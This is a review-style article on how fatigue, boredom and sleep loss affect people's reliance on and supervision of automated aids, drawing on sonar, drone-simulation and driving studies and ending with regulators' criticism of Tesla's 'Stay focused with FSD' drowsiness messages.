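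Detection with the aid held up through the night, as Smith and colleagues had expected. But nobody worked without the aid at night, so the experiment can't show that the aid was the reason. The aid made no measurable difference to detection by day, when operators found 79% of the main targets with or without it. In an earlier study by the same group, operators also kept up their performance on this simulation through about 24 hours awake without an aid. Smith and colleagues think experience and learning are more likely explanations, and that seems right.

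The measures capture operators' acceptance of the aid's circles much better than their checking. An operator could zoom in, measure the object or adjust the contrast before deciding about a circle, but the analysis covers only her final decision. She could have checked less carefully and still recognised most of the rocks, particularly after years of looking at sonar images. Accepting a circle also saved her no work, since she still had to box and rate the object. A tired operator would have had more reason to rely on the aid if pressing "Accept" had finished the job.

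The hit rate also combines targets the aid circled with targets it missed. An operator who stopped searching outside the circles would commit omission errors only on the targets the aid missed. With so few targets in each session, these errors could occur without much effect on the overall hit rate.

### Less reliable confidence, less trust

Operators' metacognitive sensitivity, or how well their confidence separated their right calls from their wrong ones, fell slightly. This matters because in real missions the navy uses confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or neutralise a threat.

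An operator's metacognitive sensitivity is the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen correct call than in a randomly chosen false alarm, with a tie counting as half. For example, she might rate her confidence in two correct calls as 4 and 3, and in two false alarms as 3 and 1. The correct call has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the other, so she scores 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. If her confidence were unrelated to her accuracy, she would score about 0.5.

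The average fell from 0.75 at baseline to 0.70 in the last session, so confidence ranked about five fewer of every 100 such pairs correctly. Operators remained as confident in their correct calls as before, at about 3.6 out of 5, but their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. A tired operator who double-checks only the objects she feels unsure about would therefore let slightly more mistakes through.

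Smith and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue, but the evidence for that is modest, with a Bayes factor of about 5 for a difference between the baseline and the last session. Operators who first used the aid in the evening, while still alert, already scored 0.71, compared with 0.78 for those who started with it in the morning. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups, since the evening group also scored slightly lower without the aid, but some of the decline could still have come from working through several sessions.

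After each aided session, operators filled in a twelve-item questionnaire about the aid. Smith and colleagues averaged the trust items, such as whether the aid was dependable and reliable, separately from the distrust items, such as whether it was deceptive or harmful. Trust fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on the seven-point scale, while distrust did not change. The evidence for the fall in trust (a Bayes factor of about 25 between the baseline and the last session) is stronger than the evidence for the change in metacognitive sensitivity.

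Operators reported on questionnaires that they trusted the aid less, but their disuse of it, meaning how often they rejected its correct circles, stayed about the same. Asking tired people how much they trust an aid is therefore a poor substitute for counting how many of its suggestions they accept.

It is also unclear whether fatigue caused the loss of trust. The aid kept circling harmless objects, and people tend to lose trust in a system that repeatedly raises false alarms. Smith and colleagues argue against this explanation because operators did not report feeling more familiar with the aid as the night went on. But operators could have grown frustrated with its mistakes without feeling more familiar with it. In their conclusion, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use may have played a part.

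### Noticing that an aid has got worse

The Navy aid was equally reliable all night, so operators never had to notice a change. In service, an aid might become less reliable when a sensor develops a fault or the survey moves to a rockier seabed. An operator who had come to trust it would then have to learn to rely on it less.

In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), psychologists Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University tested a similar kind of relearning without any automation. They had 26 adults live in a laboratory for six days and kept 13 of them awake for 62 hours. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each one or hold back. They learned which numbers to respond to by winning or losing pretend money. Then the researchers reversed the rule without telling them.

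In *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's account of the experiment, Ferguson says rested participants adapted to the reversal within 8 to 16 numbers. Sleep-deprived participants still had almost no success after 40. They had also found the original rule harder to learn, so some of their difficulty began before the reversal. Lapses of attention could not explain their failure to adapt. Their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, responded less to wins and losses, and the researchers concluded that sleep-deprived people might notice a mistake without it having its usual effect on their next decision.

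This could be a serious problem for an operator who judges an aid by its record, because she might see it make several mistakes and still accept its output. It should matter less to an operator who verifies every output, because she can catch an error without having learned from earlier ones. All but one of the night workers in Berlin caught the aid's first wrong diagnosis. So sleep loss could make people slower to notice that an aid is deteriorating even if they remain good at catching individual errors. None of the experiments described so far tested this, though researchers could do so by making an aid less reliable halfway through the night.

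*Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation* (Whitney, Hinson and colleagues, 2017) compared 34 people who had been awake for 31.5 hours with 15 rested people. Participants pressed the left button when an X followed an A, and the right button for every other pair of letters. After 160 trials, the researchers told them that the target was now a Y following a B.

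The sleep-deprived group responded correctly to the new target 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the rested group. But they also treated the old pair as the target 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the rested group. They had understood the new rule but still sometimes followed the old one. If the same holds for automation, telling tired operators that an aid has got worse will help them cope with it, though they may sometimes fall back on old habits. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much the announcement helped.

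Other research on sleep loss and mental flexibility is less consistent. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* reviews 17 studies, of which eight found impairment, six found no decline, two found slight improvement and one compared adolescents of different weights. At least three of the eight come from the Washington State researchers. A later experiment, *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, offers some independent support, since people were worse at using bad outcomes to guide their decisions after as little as eight hours of sleep deprivation. An aid's mistakes are bad outcomes of this kind if the operator finds out about them. The Navy operators had no obvious way to learn which of their decisions were wrong, and many operators in real work find out days later, if at all.

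### Learning to use an aid while short of sleep

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston set out to study sleep deprivation and automation use directly, in a trial that enrolled 22 healthy adults with engineering or programming experience. The trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, describes a plan to develop automation that adapts to offset the effects of sleep loss on people supervising robots. The researchers also wanted to know how trust relates to using that automation appropriately.

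The trial (*NCT02755493*) began in April 2016 and is listed as completed, but no results on trust or automation use appear to have been published. The missing results matter because few experiments have tested the question so directly. However, all 22 participants were in a single sleep-deprived group, so, as in the Navy study, the researchers would have had trouble separating fatigue from practice unless they trained people very thoroughly beforehand.

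A small pilot study funded by the same grant as the trial did get published. Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018), in *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays*, had eight young adults steer two small satellites around a laboratory floor, keeping them clear of each other and of simulated space debris. Each person did this once after three nights with nine hours in bed and once after three nights with about four, in random order.

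On about half the trials, participants had a basic display that showed only the satellites' current positions. On the others, an augmented display also projected where each satellite would be in three, six and nine seconds and warned of close approaches. The task was extremely hard. Each trial lasted at most two minutes, and about 93% ended in a collision or with a satellite leaving the permitted area.

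Sleep affected learning more than performance on the day. In the first session, rested and sleep-restricted participants survived for about equally long. In the second, participants who had been rested in the first session and were now short of sleep survived for 56 seconds on average, compared with 43 seconds for those who had the conditions in the opposite order. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people who first learned the task while rested developed a better strategy and kept using it when they were tired.

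The augmented display did not significantly improve survival for anyone. It did help participants who were rested in the first session judge which way the satellites were moving. Among those who started short of sleep, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Schneider and colleagues tested each group separately, so these results do not establish a difference between the groups. With eight people divided between two session orders, one or two quick learners could also have produced much of the pattern.

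The display never gave wrong advice, so the study did not test whether tired people accept an aid's errors. It does raise the possibility that sleep matters most when people are first learning what an aid can do. All the Navy operators first used their aid in the morning or early evening, before the night began, so their fairly steady use of it afterwards may not carry over to someone who first uses a new system at 3 a.m.

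## Two hours supervising simulated drones

Students who supervised simulated drones for two hours agreed with their automated aid less as time went on, on the harder of two tasks. The researchers, at the University of Central Florida, had predicted that the students would rely on the aid more. Even people who slept well can become listless after an hour or two of watching a machine that rarely needs their input, and if fatigue makes people want to do less, they should leave more of the work to the aid.

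### Fatigue from having too little to do

Desmond and Hancock distinguished two kinds of fatigue in *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001). Active fatigue comes from hours of continual adjustment, such as steering through traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that requires little or no action. They argued that automating a vehicle would change the driver's fatigue from active to passive. If so, a lighter workload should help an operator who has too much to do but make fatigue worse for one who has too little.

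*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021), a review, explains passive fatigue as a change in what seems worth the effort. The brain weighs the effort of attending to a task against the reward. As a watch goes on, attention takes more effort while the rewards become familiar and predictable, so the mind wanders to something more interesting. The review cites an experiment in which people did better on a vigilance task, and kept at it longer, when good performance earned them a reward. This suggests that they had not simply run out of capacity.

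Passive fatigue is easy to confuse with sleepiness because monotony also makes people drowsy. But a change of activity may be enough to relieve passive fatigue, whereas sleepy people need sleep. Overload differs from both, because an overloaded operator is usually tense and fully occupied.

The laboratory evidence that passive fatigue harms performance is mixed. Petros, Ferraro and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiating Active and Passive Fatigue with the use of Electroencephalography*, had 84 people do a simulated flight task for about an hour under conditions meant to produce active fatigue, passive fatigue or neither. Recordings of brain activity showed less engagement in the passive group than in the active group, but the two groups performed about equally well. In a similar comparison among 26 rested, licensed pilots, those with very little to do for an hour reacted more slowly than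 those with a moderate workload. Yet the pilots with very little to do reported a larger rise in their own engagement over the hour, so they may not have noticed their slower reactions.

### Four drones and two aids

In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) had 131 students each supervise four simulated drones. The drones followed their routes automatically and sent back images of the targets they passed. Each student had a task to do about twice a minute, counting minor ones such as answering messages.

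Two tasks had top priority, and each came with an aid. In the first, the student had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among about two dozen green shapes and pick the right number from eight options, one of which the aid highlighted. In the second, harder task, the student saw a photograph of friendly and enemy tanks that differed only slightly in their dimensions and the length of their gun barrels. The aid drew red boxes around the tanks it classed as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or choose the alternative.

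Both aids were right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. Earlier research had suggested that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid, so one group had aids above that threshold and the other had aids below it. Everyone first trained for about an hour with the aids they would use later.

The mission was dull. Task engagement, a questionnaire measure of energy, motivation and concentration, fell by 1.31 standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. The students filled in the first questionnaire before training, so the hour of training may account for some of the fall. Distress did not change, and the students rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, so they seem to have been bored rather than overwhelmed.

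Accuracy on the tank task fell late in the session, particularly among users of the less reliable aid. Their accuracy held fairly steady for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, between 90 and 105 minutes, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level. Users of the more reliable aid had a shorter and smaller late decline. In the second hour, accuracy on the diamonds was much steadier than accuracy on the tanks.

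The researchers attributed the recovery to a final burst of effort, since students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If students could recover when they saw the task was almost over, at least part of the earlier decline was probably a loss of motivation.

Wohleber and colleagues had expected tired students to save effort by agreeing with the aid more often. On the tank task, agreement fell instead, though it fell less when the aid was reliable. Students at first agreed with the aid more often than it was right, but by the end they agreed less often than it was right. Agreement on the diamond task went up and down without a clear trend.

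### What a falling agreement rate can mean

Each student received 60 tank photographs. An aid that is right 86.7% of the time gives 52 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. Here are four imaginary operators who use it:

| Operator | Right recommendations accepted (of 52) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 8) | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 52 | 8 | 100% | 86.7% |
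| Checks perfectly | 52 | 0 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Checks carelessly | 46 | 6 | 86.7% | 80% |
| Guesses | 26 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an operator accepts everything at first, and her agreement rate then drops from 100% to 86.7%. She may now be checking perfectly, or she may be like the careless checker, who has the same agreement rate but makes 12 mistakes, more than if she had never checked. A researcher can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

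An agreement rate below 86.7% is more informative. If an operator agrees with only 48 of the 60 recommendations, she must have rejected at least 4 of the 52 right ones. The students' agreement fell below the aid's accuracy, so on average they were rejecting some good advice, and better checking can't be the whole explanation for their lower agreement.

Accuracy helps too. The tank task had only two answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation automatically gave the right one. That makes it possible to work out both kinds of error from the totals:

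- Right recommendations accepted = (agreement rate + accuracy − aid's error rate) ÷ 2
- Wrong recommendations accepted = (agreement rate − accuracy + aid's error rate) ÷ 2

Both formulas give a share of all trials. For the careless checker, the first gives (86.7 + 80 − 13.3) ÷ 2 = 76.7%, or 46 of the 60 photographs. The second gives 10%, or 6 photographs.

If agreement and accuracy both fall while the aid stays equally reliable, then by the first formula people must be accepting fewer right recommendations. In the terms used for the Navy sonar operators, disuse has increased. This probably happened to the students during much of the second hour. Whether they also accepted more wrong recommendations depends on which fell further, agreement or accuracy.

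However, the aid's reliability varied slightly over the session, and the researchers tracked performance in 15-minute blocks that contained only seven to nine photographs of each type. A student who judged every photograph correctly would agree with the aid 87.5% of the time if it made one mistake in eight recommendations, but only 75% of the time if it made two. If all the students saw the images in the same order, as seems likely, one extra mistake by the aid or a few harder photographs could have shifted the average for the whole group.

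The diamond results suggest that some blocks were harder than others. Accuracy dropped sharply in the second and fourth blocks, with both the good aid and the bad one, and was much better in the blocks that followed. Fatigue doesn't usually come and go like that. A general decline in agreement over two hours is harder to explain by differences in block difficulty, but the experiment would have been more convincing if each student had seen the images in a different random order.

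The agreement rate also depends on how researchers count images that nobody opens in time. If these stay in the total, an operator who skips more images will have a lower rate even if she accepts the aid's advice as often as before on the images she opens.

### Did they tire of the aid or learn to distrust it?

The researchers suggested that judging the aid's advice is a separate task. Tired people drop tasks, so the participants may have stopped considering the recommendation and judged the tanks themselves. The researchers recognised that this would have been a poor way to save effort, because accepting the recommendation was easier than telling the tanks apart.

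The differences between students also count against the idea that fatigue made people ignore the aid. If it had, the least engaged students should have agreed with the aid least, but engagement at the end of the mission did not predict agreement in the second hour. Engagement did predict how many diamond images students left unopened, so the questionnaire did reflect some of their behaviour.

The students may instead have been learning how good the aid was. They started out agreeing with it too often and had two hours to notice its mistakes. The dissertation *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006) reports that people trusted an aid less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were recent. Learning would also explain why agreement fell further with the aid that was wrong 40% of the time.

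If the students had been learning accurately, though, they would have stopped at the aid's real reliability, but they went past it. They may have overcorrected because the tanks were hard to tell apart, and a student who misjudged one would often have concluded that the aid was wrong. Diamonds are easy to count, so students may have learned during the training hour how reliable that aid was, which would explain why agreement on that task had no clear trend afterwards.

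In the experiment, agreement fell more with the 60% aid than with the 86.7% aid, which is the opposite of what would happen if the students had only become worse at recognising tanks. Someone who relies on her own eyes will disagree with a good aid more often as her eyesight or concentration fails, even if her opinion of the aid stays the same. Suppose a student ignores the aid, her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, and her accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. Her agreement with the 86.7% aid would fall from about 79% to 68%, while her agreement with the 60% aid would fall only from 58% to 55%.

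A shift from accepting the aid's advice to ignoring it would produce the observed pattern. If someone who accepted all of the advice began judging every photograph herself, with 90% accuracy, her agreement with the aid would drop from 100% to 79% for the good aid and to 58% for the bad one. Unfortunately, the drops would be the same whether she ignored the aid because she was tired or because she distrusted it.

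As with the Navy operators, time on task and experience with the aid increased together. Researchers could separate their effects by giving half the participants a long break after 90 minutes, which should relieve fatigue without making people forget that an aid is unreliable. In the last 15 minutes of the mission, students made an extra effort and their accuracy recovered, but they still agreed with the aid less often than it was right, which weakly suggests learning rather than fatigue.

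### Busy operators also agreed less

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) used the same simulator and the same two main tasks in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*. They gave 101 students a one-hour mission with aids that were right 80% of the time. Some students had about 6 tasks a minute and others about 14. Everyone saw the same number of tank and diamond images, and all the extra work came from minor tasks.

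The researchers expected overloaded students to rely on the aid, because it was fairly reliable and they had little time. But the busier students agreed with it less on the tank task, by 0.62 standard deviations, and hardly any less on the diamond task. Lin and colleagues found that conscientious people were especially likely to override the aid when they were busy, apparently because they wanted to take charge.

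Both groups had the same time and number of images to learn about the aids, so learning is a less likely explanation here. The result fits the idea that people under pressure stop weighing the aid's advice. But the busier students were also less accurate on the tanks, and poorer judgement would have lowered their agreement with the aid too.

Matthews's slides in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* give results for the students with the heavier workload. Those who felt less engaged left more images unopened, with correlations of −0.41 for the diamonds and −0.31 for the tanks. Engagement was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the aid on either task. In both experiments, disengaged people seem to have left work undone more than they changed how they responded to the aid's advice.

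In a real system, the effect of skipping an image depends on what the aid does next. In the two-hour mission, the aid could not act without the student's consent, so an unopened image expired. Students left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes. For half the students in the overload experiment, the aid carried out its recommendation unless they chose something else in time. These students agreed with the aid slightly more often than the other half and left more images unopened. With an aid like this, a tired operator can hand over decisions by doing nothing, and a researcher who examined only the opened images would miss those decisions.

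### Boredom and shift work in real drone crews

Crews on real drone missions report boredom. In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006), Thompson, Lopez and colleagues studied 28 people at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada who worked on Predator drone missions supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and 3 intelligence staff worked rotating shifts of about eight and a half hours. Among the pilots, 92% rated their work as at least moderately boring, compared with 62% of the sensor operators.

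Shift work added a second kind of fatigue. The crews reported about seven hours of sleep a day, but much of it was poor. About 54% met the survey's criteria for shift work sleep disorder, compared with 7% of a comparison group who flew on radar surveillance aircraft. These figures come from questionnaires, not medical diagnoses. Reaction times on the PVT were 11% slower after a shift than before it, with the greatest slowing on the night shift.

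People who scored higher on a scale of task-related boredom had slower reactions. But they were already slower before the shift began, and their boredom scores did not predict how much they slowed down during it. So the study gives little evidence that boredom caused the slowing. Tired people may find the same work more boring, and 28 people are too few to be sure.

Before and after a shift, the pilots also flew a short simulated manoeuvre in which they had to change altitude, heading and airspeed at a steady rate. The display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but pilots had to work out the rate for airspeed themselves. After the shift, altitude errors were slightly smaller and heading errors had not measurably changed, but airspeed errors had risen by an average of 185%. Thompson and colleagues thought airspeed control was vulnerable to fatigue because it required mental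 arithmetic. If that is right, tired crews may do well with an instrument that does the arithmetic and then struggle when they lose it.

The study didn't measure how much crews relied on automation or how carefully they checked it. The results show that fatigue and boredom are common in this kind of work, which makes the students' two-hour mission more relevant, but they don't show that real crews would respond to an aid as the students did. Military crews also have far more training than students, and their mistakes can kill people.

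Shorter shifts may help, but changing crews has its own risks. Thompson and colleagues cite a simulation study in which Army drone operators got worse at detecting targets at night on flights of eight to ten hours but not on three-hour flights. Several military drone accidents, though, happened during a handover or because of one. In air traffic control, errors were most common in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over.

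### Checking AI tools at work

Some office workers now spend much of the day reading and correcting the output of AI tools. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) reported a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. They defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

In *'AI brain fry' is real*, Rogelberg (2026) writes that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose use required less. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from the computer.

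The survey was correlational, so it can't show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may have more AI output to check and would be tired anyway. Cause and effect are even harder to separate because one question required respondents to decide for themselves what had made them tired. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of AI users said yes when asked if they had ever had mental fatigue "that results from" excessive use or oversight of AI.

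These workers were also describing overload, with too much to read and too many decisions to make, whereas the students with four drones had too little to do. Bedard and colleagues found that people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks reported less burnout, which suggests that the kind of work left to the person matters more than the presence of AI. The lower burnout might not last if AI takes over so much that only occasional checking remains, since people might then develop passive fatigue.

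The survey gives no direct evidence on whether mentally tired workers accept more of an AI tool's output. Some respondents reported making more small mistakes, but skipped checks or anything else in a busy workday could have caused them.

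## Tired drivers and the choice to let the car drive

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided when people had an automated aid, but drivers usually decide for themselves. Many new cars have partial driving automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. If tired people hand over more of their work, tired drivers will probably switch it on more often. They would then be watching the car instead of driving it, and watching is the kind of work that sleep loss impairs most.

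### Who switches the automation on

In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (2012), Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues had people drive a monotonous route in a simulator for 35 minutes. One group had to drive manually throughout, while the other could choose to switch on full automation, for five minutes at a time according to Matthews's slides. In the last five minutes, nobody had automation, and the drivers had to respond to an emergency.

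Drivers who felt fatigued before they started were more likely to use the automation. This is direct evidence that tired people choose to hand over the driving, but it is only a correlation. The researchers compared people who happened to arrive in different states, rather than making some of them tired, and those who arrived tired may also have cared less about the experiment. Fatigue was self-reported and may have had little to do with how much the drivers had slept.

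Matthews's slides seem to reverse this finding. They list engagement before the drive as a predictor of greater automation use, but in this group's research fatigue is most closely linked to low engagement. The slide may mean only that engagement and automation use were related. It also mentions a possible "vicious cycle", which would make little sense if the freshest drivers used automation most. The published article is the better source, but the finding needs to be replicated.

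Having the automation did not relieve fatigue or stress. People who used it also became more distressed over the drive than people who did not, especially if they were prone to fatigue. This comparison is weaker because drivers chose whether to use the automation, and those who did might have become more distressed anyway. Five-minute breaks may also be too short to rest anyone.

In the emergency, drivers who had been offered automation started to steer later than those who had driven manually throughout. Matthews's slides compare 44 drivers who used the automation with 49 who didn't. If all 93 had the choice, more than half never used it, so either the users were much slower or, as Neubauer and colleagues suspected, having the choice distracted drivers.

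### Slower reactions after supervising

In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013) gave drivers no choice about using automation. They assigned 168 students to drive normally, to drive through wind gusts that needed constant correction, or to supervise a fully automated car. Students supervising the automated car watched for a failure signal that never came. After 10 or 30 minutes, everyone drove manually on a straight road without gusts, and about two and a half minutes later a parked van pulled out in front of them.

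The supervisors were the slowest to brake and steer and were more likely to crash. The drivers who faced wind gusts showed no such effect, although they had rated their work as more demanding. One would expect this pattern if passive fatigue had made the supervisors disengage.

A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that the supervisors had much less practice with the controls. Before the van appeared, they had steered the simulator for five and a half minutes, including a three-minute trial, while the other groups had driven for an extra 10 or 30 minutes. The supervisors kept their position in the lane as well as anyone, which suggests that they could handle the car, but swerving around a van takes more skill than following a straight road.

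It is also unclear whether disengagement caused the slow reactions. After the drive, the supervisors were less engaged than the students who had fought the wind, but not measurably less than those who had driven normally. In a companion experiment with 108 students, supervising did reduce engagement more than normal driving did, but the supervisors reported trying about as hard as the normal drivers, so they do not seem to have given up.

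Experiments summarised in Matthews's slides separate engagement from reaction speed more clearly. Drivers who answered text messages while the car drove itself felt less engaged and more distressed, but they responded faster to an emergency afterwards. Phone conversations and a trivia game kept drivers more engaged without changing their response times. A driver who feels alert after chatting through an automated stretch may therefore be no readier to brake. (After normal driving, texting slowed people down, so none of this is an argument for texting at the wheel.)

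### What supervision "unmasks"

Neither experiment measured sleep, but Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues did in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021), a study at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Their 59 participants wore a wrist sensor for two weeks while keeping to their usual habits, and averaged about six hours of sleep a night. The researchers did not shorten anyone's sleep because they wanted to test people as tired as ordinary drivers are.

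Each participant then came to the laboratory in the daytime for two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, in random order. They drove the car themselves in one drive and supervised with both hands on the wheel while the car drove itself in the other. On both drives they had to press a button when they saw a road sign, so they had something to do even when supervising. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different people, the third time with music that participants had chosen.

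Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which are a sign that someone is starting to fall asleep. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute version of the PVT. In this table, the average after supervising comes first and the average after driving second:

| Measure | First experiment | Repeat | With music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements during the drive | 14.5 / 5.0 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 0.8 |
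| Karolinska sleepiness (1 to 9) | 6.9 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 4.7 |
| PVT lapses | 2.3 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Mean PVT reaction time | 318 / 302 ms | 294 / 273 ms | 265 / 263 ms |

In all three experiments, people were sleepier when they supervised, according to both their own reports and their eye movements. Their attention afterwards was worse in the two experiments without music, although the difference in the first experiment could be chance because the reaction times come from only nine people. Reaction times slowed by 22 milliseconds in the repeat experiment, slightly more than the 16-millisecond difference between night and day in Berlin. A change of that size is striking after less than an hour of daytime supervision, although the comparison is rough because the tests differed in length.

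Music may have helped people stay attentive, though it did not keep them from nodding. The music group was also made up of different people, none of whom usually slept less than five hours, so they may just have been better rested.

By "unmasking", Flynn-Evans and colleagues mean that supervision revealed a need for sleep that participants already had. Driving had hidden it, perhaps because steering and watching the road together kept them stimulated. If this is right, people who sleep less should nod more when they supervise, and well-rested people should be mostly unaffected, whereas if supervision is simply boring, it should make everyone drowsy.

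The evidence for that prediction is weaker than the evidence that supervisors got sleepier. In the repeat experiment, people who usually slept less had more slow eye movements while supervising. The first experiment showed a similar trend that could have been chance, and the music experiment showed none. In its public account of the research, NASA states that the effects were stronger in people who were more sleep-deprived, but these results don't fully support that claim.

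An older simulator study, described by Saxby and colleagues, gives the idea some support. Fatigued drivers without automation steered worse on straight roads but not on bends, where they had more to do. An easy stretch of road may reveal fatigue in the same way that supervising automation does. If so, automation matters because it makes driving easy on every road.

### Is there a loop?

Put together, these studies suggest that tiredness makes automation attractive and that supervising it makes the driver sleepier still, so that she relies on it even more. The evidence for each link differs a great deal:

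| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A tired driver is more likely to switch automation on | Neubauer and colleagues' optional automation | Tested, as a correlation |
| Supervising makes her sleepier than driving would | Flynn-Evans and colleagues' three experiments | Tested by experiment |
| After supervising, she reacts more slowly to a hazard | Saxby and colleagues' emergency | Tested by experiment, without measuring sleepiness |
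| Her added sleepiness makes her use automation more | None of these studies | Inferred |

The loop only exists if drivers made sleepier by automation are then quicker to use it again, and that link could easily fail. A driver who notices her eyes closing may take back the wheel to keep herself awake, much as the Berlin students may have checked extra readings to get through the night. Using automation also added to distress among Neubauer and colleagues' drivers, and a distressed driver might switch the system off. A good test would be a simulator study with five-minute periods of automation, measuring whether people who come out of one period sleepier are quicker to start another.

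The experiments behind these links also studied different kinds of fatigue. The people who chose automation said they were fatigued, while the NASA participants were short of sleep. The NASA participants could not choose whether to supervise, and their automation never failed or needed them to take over. So the NASA results show that supervisors were less alert, but not that they would have missed a hazard.

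### "Stay focused with FSD"

In 2025, Tesla began suggesting Full Self-Driving (FSD) to drivers its software judged to be drowsy. Despite its name, FSD is partial driving automation.

Tesla's cars already had a drowsiness warning. Morris (2023), in *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks*, reported that Tesla introduced it as an optional alert with a sound and an on-screen notice. The alert reads "Driver drowsiness detected" and "Take a break" in one version of the owner's manual, Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, which suggests that the driver consider stopping to rest.

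The new messages gave different advice. MobileSyrup (2025) reported two of them that September. Drowsy drivers saw "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," and drivers who wandered between lanes saw "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused." A hacker known as Green had found the change in the code of software update 2025.32.3, according to a Reddit post quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), and people posted examples of the messages online.

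Tanya Topka, who directs the Office of Defects Investigation at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to Tesla about the function. She said it might promote FSD to drivers who could not supervise it and encourage "driver overreliance on a partial driving automation system". Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive when using FSD. Topka asked whether the company still held that position and how it was consistent with the new function. She also cited a public statement from August 2025 that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

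A year later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, raised the messages in a letter to the Transportation Secretary, which he quoted in the press release *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). He accepted that a car might reasonably suggest assistance to an alert driver who briefly drifts out of her lane, but objected to suggesting it when the car has detected that the driver may be less able to supervise. That distinction seems right, and the NASA results give it some support, since people who were short of sleep nodded more when supervising than when driving.

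*House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter. The company has said its systems require "fully attentive" drivers. But *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* (Electrek, 2026) reports that Tesla has often posted on social media about people being more rested when they drive with FSD.

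Both statements could be true of a driver worn out by two hours of heavy traffic, because automation takes away the work that is tiring her. They are harder to reconcile for a driver who slept only four hours, because she needs sleep, not a lighter workload. A message triggered by drowsiness will reach many drivers who are short of sleep. According to the manual, the drowsiness warning also works only when self-driving is not engaged. If that applies to cars with the new message, a driver who follows the suggestion turns off the warning that prompted it, though FSD has other checks on attention.

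### Would they have driven drowsy anyway?

The best defence of the message is that many drowsy drivers will not stop. They are an hour from home or late for work, and will drive drowsy even without assistance. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite estimates that drowsy driving accounts for up to 20% of crashes. Many of their participants had slow eye movements even while driving manually, and a manually driven car does not stay in its lane when the driver nods off. Flynn-Evans told NASA that the research showed people short of sleep are vulnerable in both self-driving and manually driven cars, but did not show which is safer.

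Whether assistance prevents crashes overall depends on how much it changes the crash rate per drowsy mile and how many more drowsy miles people drive because they have it. Suppose it cuts that rate by 30% and every drowsy driver uses it. Total crashes still rise if drowsy mileage grows by more than about 43%, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. The wording of a message could greatly affect how many more drowsy miles people drive. "Take a break" encourages them to stop, whereas "Stay focused with FSD" encourages them to carry on. Tesla could measure the difference by showing each message to a random half of drowsy drivers and counting how many pull over, although the regulator might reasonably object to the experiment.

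Some kinds of assistance don't require the driver to supervise the car. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite studies in which forward collision warnings, automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring reduced crash risk by 27 to 56%. The driver still drives when using these features, so their success is poor evidence that a drowsy driver should let the car steer.

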